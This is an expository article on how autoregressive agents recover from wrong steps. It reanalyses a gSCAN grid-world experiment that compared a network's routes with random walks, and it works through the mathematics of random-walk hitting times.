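# Error-correcting behaviour in autoregressive agents: goal-directed recovery versus random walks that reach a goal

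## How an autoregressive agent acts, and what counts as a wrong step

An autoregressive agent is a model that acts by producing one output at a time, each conditioned on what came before. The output may be a token (a word or piece of a word), a key press or a move on a map. Examples include a language model that clicks through a website and a small neural network that walks a figure across a grid. Such agents make mistakes, and some of them still reach the goal. Sometimes this happens because the agent was steering by the goal, but an agent that moves at random also makes mistakes and, given enough time, also reaches the goal.

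Most of what follows can be explained with one small example. An agent stands on an open grid, facing north, with the instruction to walk to a red circle three cells to the east. It has three actions: walk one cell forward, turn left, and turn right. The shortest solution takes four actions, a right turn and three steps forward. Instead, the agent turns left to face west and walks two cells. It then turns left twice to face east and walks five cells to the circle, for a total of ten actions. Setzler, Howland and Phillips (2022), in *Recursive Decoding*, found detours like this in the output of a trained network and compared them with random walks, which are sequences of moves chosen by chance without regard to the goal.

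### One action at a time

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write it as $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability that an agent with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The state is everything about the environment that affects what can happen next. On the example grid, it consists of the agent's cell, its heading and the position of the circle. How the agent got there belongs to the history, the list of earlier states and actions. If two agents are in the same cell with the same heading, and the circle is in the same place, they are in the same state, even if one started there and the other got there by mistake.

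Only some policies receive the agent's history. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the environments in which researchers train and test agents, distinguishes these policies by what the agent can observe. An agent that sees the whole state can choose well from that alone, but an agent using a website that shows one tab at a time needs its history to work out the current state. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave their language model no record of earlier positions or moves. At each step it received only the current grid and a note on whether it held a key, so nothing in its input showed whether it had just gone the wrong way.

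For a language model, the policy is next-token prediction. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, define the probability of a whole response $r$ to a prompt $p$ as a product of one-step probabilities:

$$P(r \mid p) = \prod_i P(r_i \mid p, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

An autoregressive model draws a token, appends it to its input, draws the next, and so on. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. This is the chain rule of probability, and any distribution over sequences can be written this way. "Autoregressive" therefore describes only the order in which the outputs appear, and a model that produces actions one at a time may still look ahead before choosing each one.

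Autoregressive agents are usually trained with teacher forcing, which Bachmann and Nagarajan trace to Williams and Zipser (1989). The model predicts each token of a correct answer from the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have produced itself. If the training route is "turn right, walk, walk, walk" and the network puts most of its probability on "turn left", the training procedure penalises that prediction, then goes on to the second action as though the agent had turned right. The network therefore gets no practice at acting from a wrong position. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) concludes that a model trained this way never learns to recover from failure. *Nipping the Drift in the Bud* (2026) describes the same mismatch between training and use, which researchers call exposure bias, in agents that follow written directions through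 visual scenes. These agents train on correct states and then have to act in states that result from their own actions.

A mistake probably doesn't always put the agent in a situation it never saw in training. How unfamiliar the situation is depends on what the input contains. If the agent receives a fresh picture of the grid at every step, then facing west with the circle five cells behind it may look exactly like the starting position of another training example, and the right action is the same in both.

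Control engineering distinguishes between open-loop and closed-loop systems. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, on the companion site to a textbook on feedback, defines two systems as a closed loop when they are connected in a cycle, each influencing the other, and as an open loop when the cycle is broken. An open-loop agent observes the grid once and produces all its actions from that observation. A closed-loop agent observes the grid again after each action. Autoregression makes this distinction slightly less sharp, because an open-loop model still has its own earlier actions in its input. It could in principle infer from "turn left, walk, walk" that it is now two cells west of its start and facing the wrong way. But it cannot detect a slippery floor or somebody moving the circle. An open-loop agent can therefore correct its own bad choice if it tracks its position well enough, but it can recover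 from an outside disturbance only by luck.

### What makes a step wrong

Let $d(s)$ be the number of actions on the shortest route from state $s$ to the goal. A step from $s$ to $s'$ is wrong if $d(s') \geq d(s)$, meaning the shortest remaining route is no shorter than before. In the example, $d$ starts at 4. The left turn raises it to 5, since the agent now needs two turns and three steps, and the two steps west raise it to 6 and then 7. Each later action lowers it by one, so the agent takes three wrong steps and seven good ones.

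No single action can shorten the route by more than one, so the cost of the mistakes adds up exactly. For an agent that arrives after $T$ actions,

$$T = d(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (1 + \Delta_t), \qquad \Delta_t = d(s_{t+1}) - d(s_t).$$

A good step adds nothing to the sum, and a step that leaves the distance unchanged adds one. Each of the three wrong steps in the example adds two, which accounts for the six surplus actions.

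The definition works only if distance is measured in actions and the state includes the agent's heading. If distance were measured in cells, every turn would leave it unchanged and so count as a wrong step, including the turn that begins the shortest route.

Counting this way also avoids treating harmless variants as errors. Once the agent is facing west, it has to turn round, and it can make either two right turns or two left turns; either pair takes $d$ from 7 to 5. Setzler and colleagues note that their network's departures from the reference answer were often arbitrary in this way. A scorer that compares each action with a single reference sequence will mark such a variant as an error and then, when the agent reaches the goal, as an error from which it recovered.

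In the grids that Arghal and colleagues use, a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The distance stays the same, so the move is a wrong step that wastes one action. Other models write out a path as a list of coordinates, with nothing to enforce the walls. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained models of this type using transformers, the neural network design behind current language models. They scored whether a path reached the target separately from whether it stayed in the corridors. One small model, trained only on mazes without forks, reached the target in 94.5% of six-by-six mazes with forks, but only 37.5% of its paths stayed in the corridors, so in at least 57% of the mazes it arrived by going through a wall. A jump through a wall can cut the remaining distance, and the distance rule alone would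 score it as progress, so moves have to be checked for legality before the rule is applied.

Recovery means reaching the goal after a wrong step, by any legal route. Restoration is a narrower term for undoing the step so that the environment returns to its earlier state. The agent in the example recovers without restoring the earlier state, because it started facing north but faces east when it passes back through its starting cell.

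### Four explanations of the same recovery

The simplest explanation is that the agent reached the circle by chance. On this account, it drew its moves without regard to the circle, and some of them happened to turn it around and take it there.

Under state feedback, the agent chooses each action from the present state alone, with no record that an error occurred. If it is facing west and the circle is five cells behind it, it turns, just as it would if it had started there. A thermostat likewise responds to the gap between the actual and the desired temperature, whether an open window or a faulty boiler caused it.

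Detecting and correcting an error also requires an internal signal that a past step was wrong, and that signal must affect what the agent does next. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) explains why this signal cannot be the same one that made the choice. If a single quantity both selects an answer and sets the confidence in it, the selected answer always has the highest confidence, and the model has no basis for concluding that it erred. Detection therefore requires a second evaluation that is at least partly independent of the first. Even when a model has the relevant information, it may not act on it. Okcu and colleagues give three cases in which their model, asked about its surroundings, correctly reported that a direction was blocked but still chose to move that way.

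Planning means choosing an action by representing and comparing future steps towards a goal. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a language model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to produce that word later and also shapes the words in between so that they fit. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that plans writes "an" because it already represents "accountant". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls it improvisation when the representation has an effect only just before the word appears. On the grid, a planning agent turns round because it has represented the route east and found it better than the alternatives.

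These explanations can overlap, because a planner may work from the present state alone and a detected error may trigger a new plan. But the explanations still predict different behaviour when an experimenter moves the goal just after the wrong step, or forces the agent into the same wrong step again.

| Explanation | If the goal moves | If the same error happens again |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The moves do not change; the agent reaches the new spot no sooner than it would with no goal there | The same mix of moves as before, and a later arrival |
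| State feedback | The agent heads for the new goal, provided the policy depends on the goal's position | The same response, with the same probabilities, whenever the state is the same |
| Error detection and correction | The agent may first undo the flagged step, even if the new goal has made it a good one | The response can change with repetition, for instance by avoiding the action that failed |
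| Planning | A new route, including moves away from the goal where a wall requires them | A new route from wherever the agent stands, and one that avoids the trouble spot if the agent can anticipate the error |

Suppose the circle jumps to a cell further west just after the agent has walked west. An agent using state feedback or planning keeps walking west. An agent acting on an earlier error signal might turn round first, unless the signal updates when the goal moves. A cleaner test compares two agents in the same present state, only one of which got there by mistake. If they use only state feedback, they should behave the same way.

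A state-feedback policy that always gives the same action in the same state could keep an agent in a loop forever. If the agent turned left at the start, it will turn left again whenever it returns to that cell facing north. The agent in the example avoids this loop only because it comes back through the cell with a different heading.

An agent can also fail to follow a moved goal without acting randomly, whether or not we call its behaviour goal-directed. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained on mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and navigated competently to the corner.

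State feedback and planning are the hardest pair to tell apart from behaviour alone, because a policy that has learned the right action for every state of a grid acts on that grid exactly as a planner would. Testing the agent on an unfamiliar layout may distinguish them. If it doesn't, the evidence has to come from inside the model.

### Null models, probes and interventions

A null model is a simulated agent that lacks the ability in question, run on the same task to show what chance alone would produce. In the example, a simple null chooses each of the three actions with equal probability. Starting two cells west of the start and facing west, an agent can reach the circle in seven actions only by turning left twice or right twice and then walking five times. The null does one of these with probability $2/3^7$, or about once in 1,100 attempts. Yet on a small enclosed grid with no limit on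 steps, it almost always reaches the circle eventually. Reaching the circle is therefore strong evidence of steering only if the agent gets there quickly, and weak evidence otherwise. Arghal and colleagues use a simpler null when they try to read a language model's next $N$ moves from its internal activity. With four possible moves, random guessing gets all $N$ right with probability $0.25^N$. Their readout got the next five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Always predicting that the agent will keep going straight would presumably also beat 0.1%, and the 7.3% would be less impressive against that null.

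A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained a separate probe for each possible wall and could reconstruct much of a maze from the activations at a single token. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many later numbers, even though the task requires no planning. Similarly, a probe that seems to detect that the agent has just erred may only be detecting that the agent faces away from the circle, which is a fact about the present state and therefore consistent with state feedback.

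An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations, made to test whether they cause the behaviour. Mini and colleagues raised one activation out of 32,768, in a part of the network that tracked the cheese, and the network often walked to the matching place in the maze. The edit did not work for every location, but where it did, it showed that the representation was helping to steer. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, got the opposite result with an error signal. Their probe scored a wrong chain of reasoning above a correct one about 95% of the time in one model. Subtracting the signal's direction from the activations during reasoning raised accuracy by at most four percentage points, and mixing the activations equally with those from correct reasoning cut that model's accuracy from 65% to zero. Such a failure is harder to interpret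 than a success, because the signal may have no influence on the reasoning, or the edit may have been too crude and damaged everything around it. Okcu and colleagues, whose edits rarely changed their agent's move in the intended direction, conclude only that those particular edits gave little control.

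## The grid-world experiment that compared recoveries with random walks

Setzler and colleagues set out to make a network follow instructions that call for a sequence of actions it has never produced, rather than to study recovery. Their method partly worked. Many of the network's routes reached the target without matching the reference answer, and some of these went wrong first and then came back. To check whether the network had reached the target by chance, they compared its routes with those of a simulated agent that moved at random.

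### A direction missing from the training data

The task comes from gSCAN (grounded SCAN), a benchmark introduced in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) to test whether networks can combine familiar ideas in new ways. Each example has a written command, a grid and a reference sequence of actions. The standard grid is six cells by six and contains an agent and several objects of different colours, shapes and sizes. A command might be "walk to the small red circle". Commands can also ask the agent to push or pull an object, and can include an adverb such as "hesitantly" or "while spinning". The agent has six actions: walk, push, pull, stay, turn left and turn right. The network receives the grid as a table of symbols, so it does not have to recognise objects in an image.

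The training set has 367,933 examples. Several test sets each contain something that the training set leaves out. In the one relevant here, the target is south-west of the agent, which never happens in training. The agent learns in training to walk west, towards targets to the west and north-west, and to walk south, towards targets to the south and south-east, but it has to do both on one trip only in the test.

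The reference routes cover the horizontal distance first and then the vertical. Suppose the agent faces east and the target is one cell west and one cell south. The reference answer is left, left, walk, left, walk. The agent could instead go south first, with right, walk, right, walk, which takes four actions instead of five. In this test set, the reference route is always one action longer than the shortest route. The first left turn in the example counts as a wrong step under the definition used so far, because the agent still needs four actions after it.

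Ruis and colleagues write that either order is acceptable at test. However, the benchmark is usually scored by exact match, which counts a solution as correct only if the whole sequence agrees with the reference, so an agent that takes the shorter route south and then west scores zero.

Networks fail this test mainly because they miss the target, not because they are scored by exact match. The original baseline scored 97.69% on a random test set and 0% on the south-west one. Ruis and colleagues found that it ended in the correct row or column 63.10% of the time, typically because it walked all the way west or all the way south and then failed to turn. Its attention weights, which show how heavily the network draws on each cell, pointed to the correct target, so they concluded that the network had located the target but could not produce the route. Attention weights are only suggestive evidence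 of this, but a stronger network failed in the same way. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, trained a transformer that scored above 99% on five of the benchmark's eight test sets and 0% on the south-west one. It finished in the right column 33% of the time and in the right row 45% of the time, but never in the right cell. In one case the target was one cell south and one cell west, and the network produced only "turn right, walk", which is the first half of the shortest route.

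### Predicting from an updated grid

Setzler and colleagues used the same general type of network as the original baseline. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads the command word by word while keeping a running memory, and a CNN (convolutional neural network) passes small filters over the grid to describe each cell and its surroundings. A second LSTM, the decoder, uses both outputs to produce the actions.

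The baseline encodes the grid once, at the start, and the decoder then generates the whole action sequence in open loop, as defined earlier. When it chooses the ninth action, its description of the grid is eight actions old, so it has to track the agent's position and heading in its own memory.

In Recursive Decoding, the network receives the command and the current grid and predicts a single action. A program carries out that action, moving or turning the agent on the grid. The network then encodes the new grid from scratch and predicts the next action, and this repeats until the sequence ends. Training also proceeds one action at a time, on the intermediate grids along the reference routes. This is meant to break a long, unfamiliar sequence into single decisions that each resemble one from training.

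The exact-match scores on the south-west test set were as follows.

| Network | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Baseline, whole sequence from the first grid | 0% |
| Baseline, also trained on intermediate grids | 0.29% |
| Recursive Decoding, original starting direction | 3.11% |
| Recursive Decoding, randomised starting direction | 43.60% |

The second row is a control for the amount of training data. Recursive Decoding trains the network on many more grids than the baseline, because every step of every training route yields a new one, and this extra data might have caused the improvement. To test this, Setzler and colleagues gave the intermediate grids to a network that still produced its whole sequence in one pass. It scored 0.29%, so the extra grids alone achieve almost nothing.

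The last two rows show that re-encoding the grid isn't sufficient either. Most of the gain appeared only when the agent's starting direction varied, probably because of what the training data contain. In the original data, the agent starts facing east. On the reference route to a south-west target, it walks west until the target is due south and then has to turn left. But with plain walking commands, an agent in training never faces west while the target is due south, because it turns west only for targets to the west or north-west, and then it either arrives or turns north. Random starting directions put this situation at the start of some training examples, whereas without them the network first encounters it in the middle of the test. The opening of each test route is new either way, since the target is still to the south-west.

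The 43.60% is an average over several training runs, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. It is well above earlier results, but the size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Setzler and colleagues give 5.73% as the previous state of the art, while Qiu and colleagues list 11.52% for a specialised network by Kuo and colleagues.

Setzler and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the current time step from each network's activations. They ran it on a different gSCAN task, in which networks train on sequences of up to 15 actions and then have to produce longer ones. The probe was right 99.54% of the time for the baseline and 22.43% of the time for Recursive Decoding. If the baseline's choices depend on the step number, that would explain why it fails on longer sequences, because it has never learned what to do at step 16. With Recursive Decoding, the network has much less information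 about the step number and presumably relies more on the grid. This is a plausible explanation for the south-west result too, but they did not use the probe to test it there.

### Routes that arrive without matching the reference

Exact match considerably understates how often the network with Recursive Decoding succeeded. On simple walking commands, 86.32% of its solutions were valid, meaning that they took the agent to the target. Of these valid solutions, 37.45% were non-canonical, meaning that they differed from the reference sequence. Together, these figures imply that about 54% of the simple walking commands led to the reference route, 32% to another successful route, and 14% to failure.

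Restricting the count to simple walking commands makes sense because an adverb can make a longer route correct. For example, "while spinning" requires four left turns before each step, and scoring by distance alone would count each spin as a series of mistakes.

Some of the non-canonical solutions are harmless variants, such as going south before west. In others, the agent makes an error and then recovers.

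The training data give a reason to expect recoveries in this setup. Suppose the agent walks one cell too far west. The target is now to the south-east, and the training data contain many examples with targets in that direction. Before the mistake, the target was to the south-west or due south of an agent facing west, and the original training data lack both situations. A wrong step can therefore move the agent from a situation missing from its training data to a familiar one, where it acts reliably. Nobody seems to have checked how often this happened. It is a separate question whether such a correction amounts to more than feedback from the current grid.

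### The comparison with a random walk

Setzler and colleagues built a null model to test whether some of the non-canonical routes could have reached the target by random wandering. As in the simple null described earlier, the agent walked forward, turned left or turned right with equal probability at each step. The simulation ended as soon as the agent reached the target, so the walk always succeeded eventually and the agent never had to decide when to stop.

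The network's non-canonical solutions were about 5 tokens, or actions, longer than the canonical route, while the random walks were about 250 longer. The number of actions a random walk takes to first reach the goal is called its hitting time, and it can be in the hundreds even on a grid of 36 cells. A paired t-test, which compares two measurements on the same items, gave $t(3238) = -55.63$. The 3238 is one less than the number of pairs, so the test covered 3,239 solutions.

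With a $t$ value of this size, chance is not a serious explanation for the difference in average length. But the value grows with the number of pairs, so it says little about how far apart the two sets of lengths are. For $n$ pairs,

$$t = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D / \sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the average difference and $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Dividing 55.63 by $\sqrt{3239} \approx 56.9$ gives 0.98, so the average difference is about one standard deviation. If 5 and 250 are both means, the average difference is about 245 actions and the standard deviation is about 250. Almost all of that spread must come from the random walks. Some of them ran to many hundreds of actions, and others reached the target quite quickly.

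The test shows that the network's solutions, taken together, are far shorter than random walks, but not that any given solution is too short to have arisen by chance. If the network took 60 actions to reach the goal on one grid, that route would be well within the range of random-walk lengths, however short the other 3,238 routes were on average.

The comparison also leaves out the network's failures by including only valid solutions, whereas every random walk ran until it reached the target. The network never reached the target on roughly 14% of simple walking commands, so those attempts had no solution length to compare. Whether the random-walk baseline was fair in other respects depends on what kind of chance behaviour it is meant to represent.

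### Harmless variants and recoveries in one sample

A bigger problem is that the test sample mixes recoveries with routes on which nothing went wrong. In the main text, Setzler and colleagues write that they compared the "error correcting" solutions with random walks, but according to their appendix, they compared all the non-canonical solutions.

A route that goes south first and then west shows how much this could matter. It is one action shorter than the canonical route and contains no wrong step, so the fact that it is shorter than a random walk tells us nothing about recovery. If half of the 3,239 solutions were of this kind, each at $-1$ relative to the canonical route, the other half would have to average 11 for the overall average to be 5. If nine in ten were of this kind, the remaining tenth would have to average 59. The pooled average is therefore consistent with very different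 levels of ability to recover.

The pooled figures show that the network sometimes recovered from a wrong step and reached the target. If its solutions averaged 5 actions more than the canonical route, some were longer than the shortest route, and on a plain walking command any longer route that reaches the target must contain a wrong step. The figures don't show how often the network recovered or how long it took to get back.

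Setzler and colleagues don't say how many solutions were error-correcting, and they show only one example. Counting them would not have been hard. A program could replay each solution, compute the shortest remaining distance after every action, and pick out the routes in which some action wasted more than the one that the reference also wastes. The same replay would give the position and heading from which each recovery began. Comparing the recovery with random walks from that point would test it directly, whereas comparing whole routes also gives the network credit for its correct actions before the mistake.

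I think the experiment gives good evidence that the network generally used the target to choose its moves, but only weak evidence about what it did after an error.

### Later work on gSCAN

Later studies of gSCAN do not appear to have used the null-model test. They measure success by exact match, so they count every recovery as a failure, however quickly the agent corrects its error.

Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023) examine the south-west result most closely, in *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*. They list Recursive Decoding's 43.60% beside scores of 0 to 11.52% for other published methods. In their own method, one network generates worked examples of related commands on the same grid, and a second network receives these before it answers. This method scored 80% on a test that combines "pull" with "while spinning", but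 only 3% on the south-west test. Even when a rule chose the demonstrations using information the network would not normally have, the south-west score was 50%. Spilsbury and colleagues count a success only when the agent performs the expected sequence exactly, so we cannot tell from their figures whether any of the failed routes reached the target another way.

Two other approaches in their comparison scored zero on the south-west test. One was a transformer from *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal, 2022). The other, from *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation* (Ruis and Lake, 2022), divided the task among separate networks for perception, navigation, interaction and manner of movement. Ruis and Lake were mainly interested in adverbs and invented more of them by rule. One rule replaces a step east with a step north, a step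 east and a step south. The command then requires a detour, and anyone who repeated the random-walk test on these data would have to separate such detours from mistakes.

Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning from Text*, used the language model GPT-3 to turn each command in the south-west test into a few logical facts. A solver with handwritten rules then worked out the actions from these facts. The system scored 100% on the first 1,000 examples. The solver made no planning mistakes when the facts were correct, so its routes contain no recoveries to compare with a random walk.

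## How long a random walk takes to reach a goal

The random walks that Setzler and colleagues simulated were about 250 actions longer than the reference routes, on a grid where no two cells are more than ten steps apart. Random movement normally takes this long to reach a goal even in a small space, and the mathematics of hitting times explains why. It also shows that an agent needs only a slight bias towards the goal to beat a random walk, and that a single random walk may be far shorter or longer than the average.

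### A walk along a line

The simplest case is a row of cells numbered 0 to $N$, with the goal at $N$. A walker starts at cell 0 and at each step moves one cell towards the goal with probability $p$, or one cell away with probability $q = 1 - p$. The exception is cell 0, which has a wall behind it, so the walker always moves from there to cell 1.

Let $c(k)$ be the expected number of steps the walker needs to get from cell $k$ to cell $k+1$ for the first time. At the wall, $c(0) = 1$. From any other cell, the walker takes one step, and with probability $p$ it has arrived. Otherwise it is in cell $k-1$. It then needs $c(k-1)$ steps on average to get back to cell $k$, and another $c(k)$ to get from there to $k+1$. So

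$$c(k) = 1 + q\,[c(k-1) + c(k)], \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad c(k) = \frac{1 + q\,c(k-1)}{p}.$$

For a fair walk, with $p = q = 1/2$, this becomes $c(k) = c(k-1) + 2$. The values are the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the first $N$ of them add up to $N^2$. A fair walk over ten cells therefore takes 100 steps on average, compared with 10 for the direct route.

*Summary of Readings on Random Walks on Graphs* (Chu, 2018) derives the same result another way. On a path with $k$ links, a fair walker spends $1/(2k)$ of its time at the far end, so it returns there every $2k$ steps on average. The first of those steps takes it to the neighbouring cell, which leaves $2k-1$ for the way back. Chu also gives the average number of steps from any cell $i$ to the goal as $N^2 - i^2$. A walker that starts at cell 9, right next to the goal, needs 19 steps on average, because half of these walkers arrive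 on the first step and the other half step away and take an average of 37 steps in total.

On a line with no wall behind the start, a fair walker still reaches the goal eventually, but so many walks wander far away that the average time is infinite (*Trajectory-to-trajectory fluctuations in first-passage phenomena in bounded domains*, 2013). The average is also infinite on an unbounded plane, and it becomes finite once the walker is confined (*Random walks and Brownian motion*). The average walk length in a null model therefore depends on the size of the enclosure as well as the distance to the goal.

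### A slight bias is enough

If the walker steps towards the goal more often than away from it, the same recurrence gives an expected total of

$$\frac{N}{p-q} - \frac{2pq}{(p-q)^2}\left[1 - \left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^N\right].$$

For long lines the first term dominates, so the time grows in proportion to the distance rather than to its square.

| Chance of stepping towards the goal | Expected steps, 10 cells | Expected steps, 100 cells |
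|---|---|---|
| 40% | 630 | about $5 \times 10^{18}$ |
| 50% (fair) | 100 | 10,000 |
| 55% | 57 | 950 |
| 60% | 38 | 488 |
| 90% | 12 | 125 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

A walker that moves towards the goal on only 60% of its steps covers ten cells in an average of 38 steps, against 100 for the fair walk, and over a hundred cells it is about twenty times as fast. So when an agent's average route is much shorter than a random walk's, we can conclude that its moves are biased towards the goal, but the bias may be slight. It also need not depend on where the goal is, since a fixed tendency to move right would produce the same numbers on a line whose goal is at the right-hand end.

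Perotti and Billoni (2018), in *Smart random walkers*, measure how much information a walker needs to have such a bias. At each junction, they take the logarithm of the number of exits and subtract the entropy of the walker's choice, a measure of how unpredictable that choice is. A fair walker scores zero. On the line, a walker that never makes a wrong move uses one bit at every cell where it has a choice, while the 60% walker uses about 0.03 bits. Perotti and Billoni find a similar pattern in larger networks, where a small penalty on long paths considerably reduces the typical length of a walk.

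A slightly biased walker is much harder to identify from a single run. About 22% of fair walks over ten cells finish within 38 steps, so one run of that length wouldn't be unusual for a fair walker.

### An agent with a heading

For an agent that has to turn before it can change direction, the 36 cells and four headings of the experiment's grid make 144 states. Let $h(s)$ be the expected number of actions that the null agent needs from state $s$. It is zero in the four states where the agent stands on the target. Everywhere else,

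$$h(s) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\,[h(s_{\text{walk}}) + h(s_{\text{left}}) + h(s_{\text{right}})],$$

where the three terms in brackets refer to the states that follow each action. If walking into a wall has no effect, $s_{\text{walk}}$ is the same as $s$ for an agent that faces one. This gives 140 linear equations in 140 unknowns, which a computer can solve almost instantly, so nobody has to simulate thousands of walks to find the mean.

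We can see why the answers run into the hundreds by considering a simpler walker that has no heading and moves to a random neighbouring cell at each step. According to Chu's notes, if every link between neighbouring cells is treated as a one-ohm resistor, the expected number of steps in a round trip between two cells is twice the number of links in the grid multiplied by the resistance between those two cells. A six-by-six grid has 60 links, and the resistance between opposite corners is about 2.37 ohms. A round trip between those corners therefore takes about 284 steps on average, and by symmetry a one-way trip takes about 142, compared with 10 by the shortest route.

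A random walker that starts close to the target can still take a long time to reach it. A corner cell has two links, so this walker spends 2/120 of its time there and returns every 60 steps on average. The first of those steps takes it to a cell next to the corner, so getting back from there takes 59 steps on average. A walker that starts ten times as far away needs only 2.4 times as long, because most walks that start nearby miss the corner and wander over the rest of the grid before finding it.

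Having a heading slows the walk further, because the null agent spends two-thirds of its actions turning and so changes cell on at most one action in three. It makes up for some of this because a third of its forward moves directly follow another forward move and continue in the same direction. After one or more random turns, its new direction is on average unrelated to the old one. In open space, the mean squared distance from the start therefore grows two-thirds as fast per action as it does for the simpler walker. The search should then take roughly 1.5 times as long, which raises 142 to about 210, before counting the actions lost to walking into walls. The tendency to keep a direction can itself shorten a search. *Optimizing persistent random searches* (2011) analyses walkers with this tendency on a confined lattice and finds that the right amount of persistence can minimise the search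 time.

### Why the lengths are roughly exponential

Random walks on the same grid vary enormously in length, and they do so in a predictable way. A walk that has missed the target for a while has largely forgotten where it started. Its chance of arriving in the next few actions is about the same whether it has been going for 100 actions or 500. *Asymptotically exponential hitting times and metastability* (2014) describes the general pattern for rare targets, in which a process makes many nearly independent failed attempts and then one quick successful one. If the chance of success stays constant over time, the waiting time follows an exponential distribution. *Mean field conditions for coalescing random walks* (2011) gives its definition for a mean of $m$:

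$$P(T \geq t) = e^{-t/m}.$$

With a mean of 250 actions, about one in 250 of the walks still under way reaches the goal at each action. The standard deviation is also 250 actions, because the standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean. Half of the walks finish within $m \ln 2$ actions, or about 69% of the mean $m$, and a quarter finish within $m \ln(4/3)$, or about 29%.

Very long walks must become rare at least this quickly, up to a constant factor in the rate. *Missing Mass Concentration for Markov Chains* (2020) gives the standard method, which cuts a long path into equal chunks. Let $M$ be the mean hitting time from the starting state where it is longest. In each chunk of $2M$ actions, at least half of the remaining walks must reach the goal, wherever they are when the chunk begins, or the mean from some state would be larger than $M$. After ten chunks, fewer than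 one walk in a thousand has yet to reach the goal.

How closely the whole distribution of hitting times follows an exponential depends on the space. Berestycki, Hermon and Teyssier (2026), in *Stationary hitting times on vertex-transitive graphs*, sharpen an older error bound by Aldous and Brown. On a ring of cells, the bound does not shrink as the ring grows, because the walker takes about as long to reach the target as it does for its position to stop depending much on where it started. The ten-cell line behaves similarly. Its fair walks take 100 steps on average with a standard deviation of 81, whereas the two would be equal for an exponential. On an $m$-by-$m$ grid whose opposite edges are joined, Aldous and Brown's bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\log m$, and Berestycki and colleagues improve this to $(1/\log m)^2$. Both shrink slowly, so the exponential can only be an approximation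 on a six-by-six grid.

Their theorem also assumes that the walk is reversible, meaning that in the long run it makes each move as often as the opposite move. An agent with a heading breaks this assumption, since it can walk forward in one action but must turn round before walking back. *First hitting and strong metastability times* (2018) extends the analysis to non-reversible walks from any starting point and gives an exact expression for the error. For the grid experiment, though, the published lengths are a more direct check.

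### The 2022 figures recalculated

Setzler and colleagues also report that the excess length of the random walks has a median of 176 actions and a lower quartile of 79. They do not compare these figures with an exponential distribution, but one with a mean of 250 has a similar median (173) and lower quartile (72).

The fit improves if the walk has a short delay before it can reach the target, which makes sense for an agent that starts some distance away. A delay of 10 actions followed by an exponential wait with a mean of 239 matches the reported quartile and median. It also predicts an overall mean of 249, although the mean was not used to choose the delay or the wait.

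The reported $t$ statistic of 55.63 follows almost entirely from the shape of this distribution and the number of pairs. An exponential with a mean of 250 also has a standard deviation of 250, so an average difference of 245 actions over 3,239 pairs gives

$$t \approx \frac{245}{250/\sqrt{3239}} \approx 56.$$

This is close to the maximum that the null model allows. A network that always matched the reference length could beat the random walks by at most their mean, which is also their standard deviation, so the ceiling for $t$ is about $\sqrt{3239}$, or 57. Sixteen pairs would have given a $t$ of about 4, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the average. A much worse network, whose solutions were all 125 actions too long, would still have passed easily, with a $t$ of about 28.

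The quartiles are more informative about the network than the $t$ statistic. A quarter of its non-canonical solutions were within one action of the reference length, and half were within four. A harmless change in the order of the two directions alters the length by at most one action, so the roughly half of solutions that were four or more actions longer than the reference must have contained at least one wrong step. This rules out the possibility that nearly all the non-canonical solutions were harmless variants. The network also usually recovered quickly compared with the random walks, which had a median excess of 176 actions.

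The exponential is also useful for judging a single route. For example, about one random walk in five exceeds the reference by 60 actions or fewer. The approximation is unreliable for very short walks. For an excess of at most 5 actions, the plain exponential gives a probability of 2% and the version with a delay gives zero, so it would be better to calculate the probability exactly from the 144 states.

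Comparing a route with the full range of random-walk lengths is also safer than comparing it with their mean. Mattos and Mejía-Monasterio (2012), in *First passages in bounded domains*, simulated pairs of independent walks from the same starting point. In some two-dimensional enclosures, the two walks' arrival times often differed so much that the mean time described neither well. If arrival times are exponentially distributed, one walk takes at least three times as long as the other in half of all pairs.

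### How often chance corrects an error

A random walk also often undoes individual wrong steps. On the line, a fair walker that has just stepped away from the goal steps back towards it half the time, or always if it is at the wall. Well away from the wall, it gets back to its previous cell within five steps 69% of the time. Seeing an agent make a mistake and then undo it is therefore very weak evidence that it noticed the mistake.

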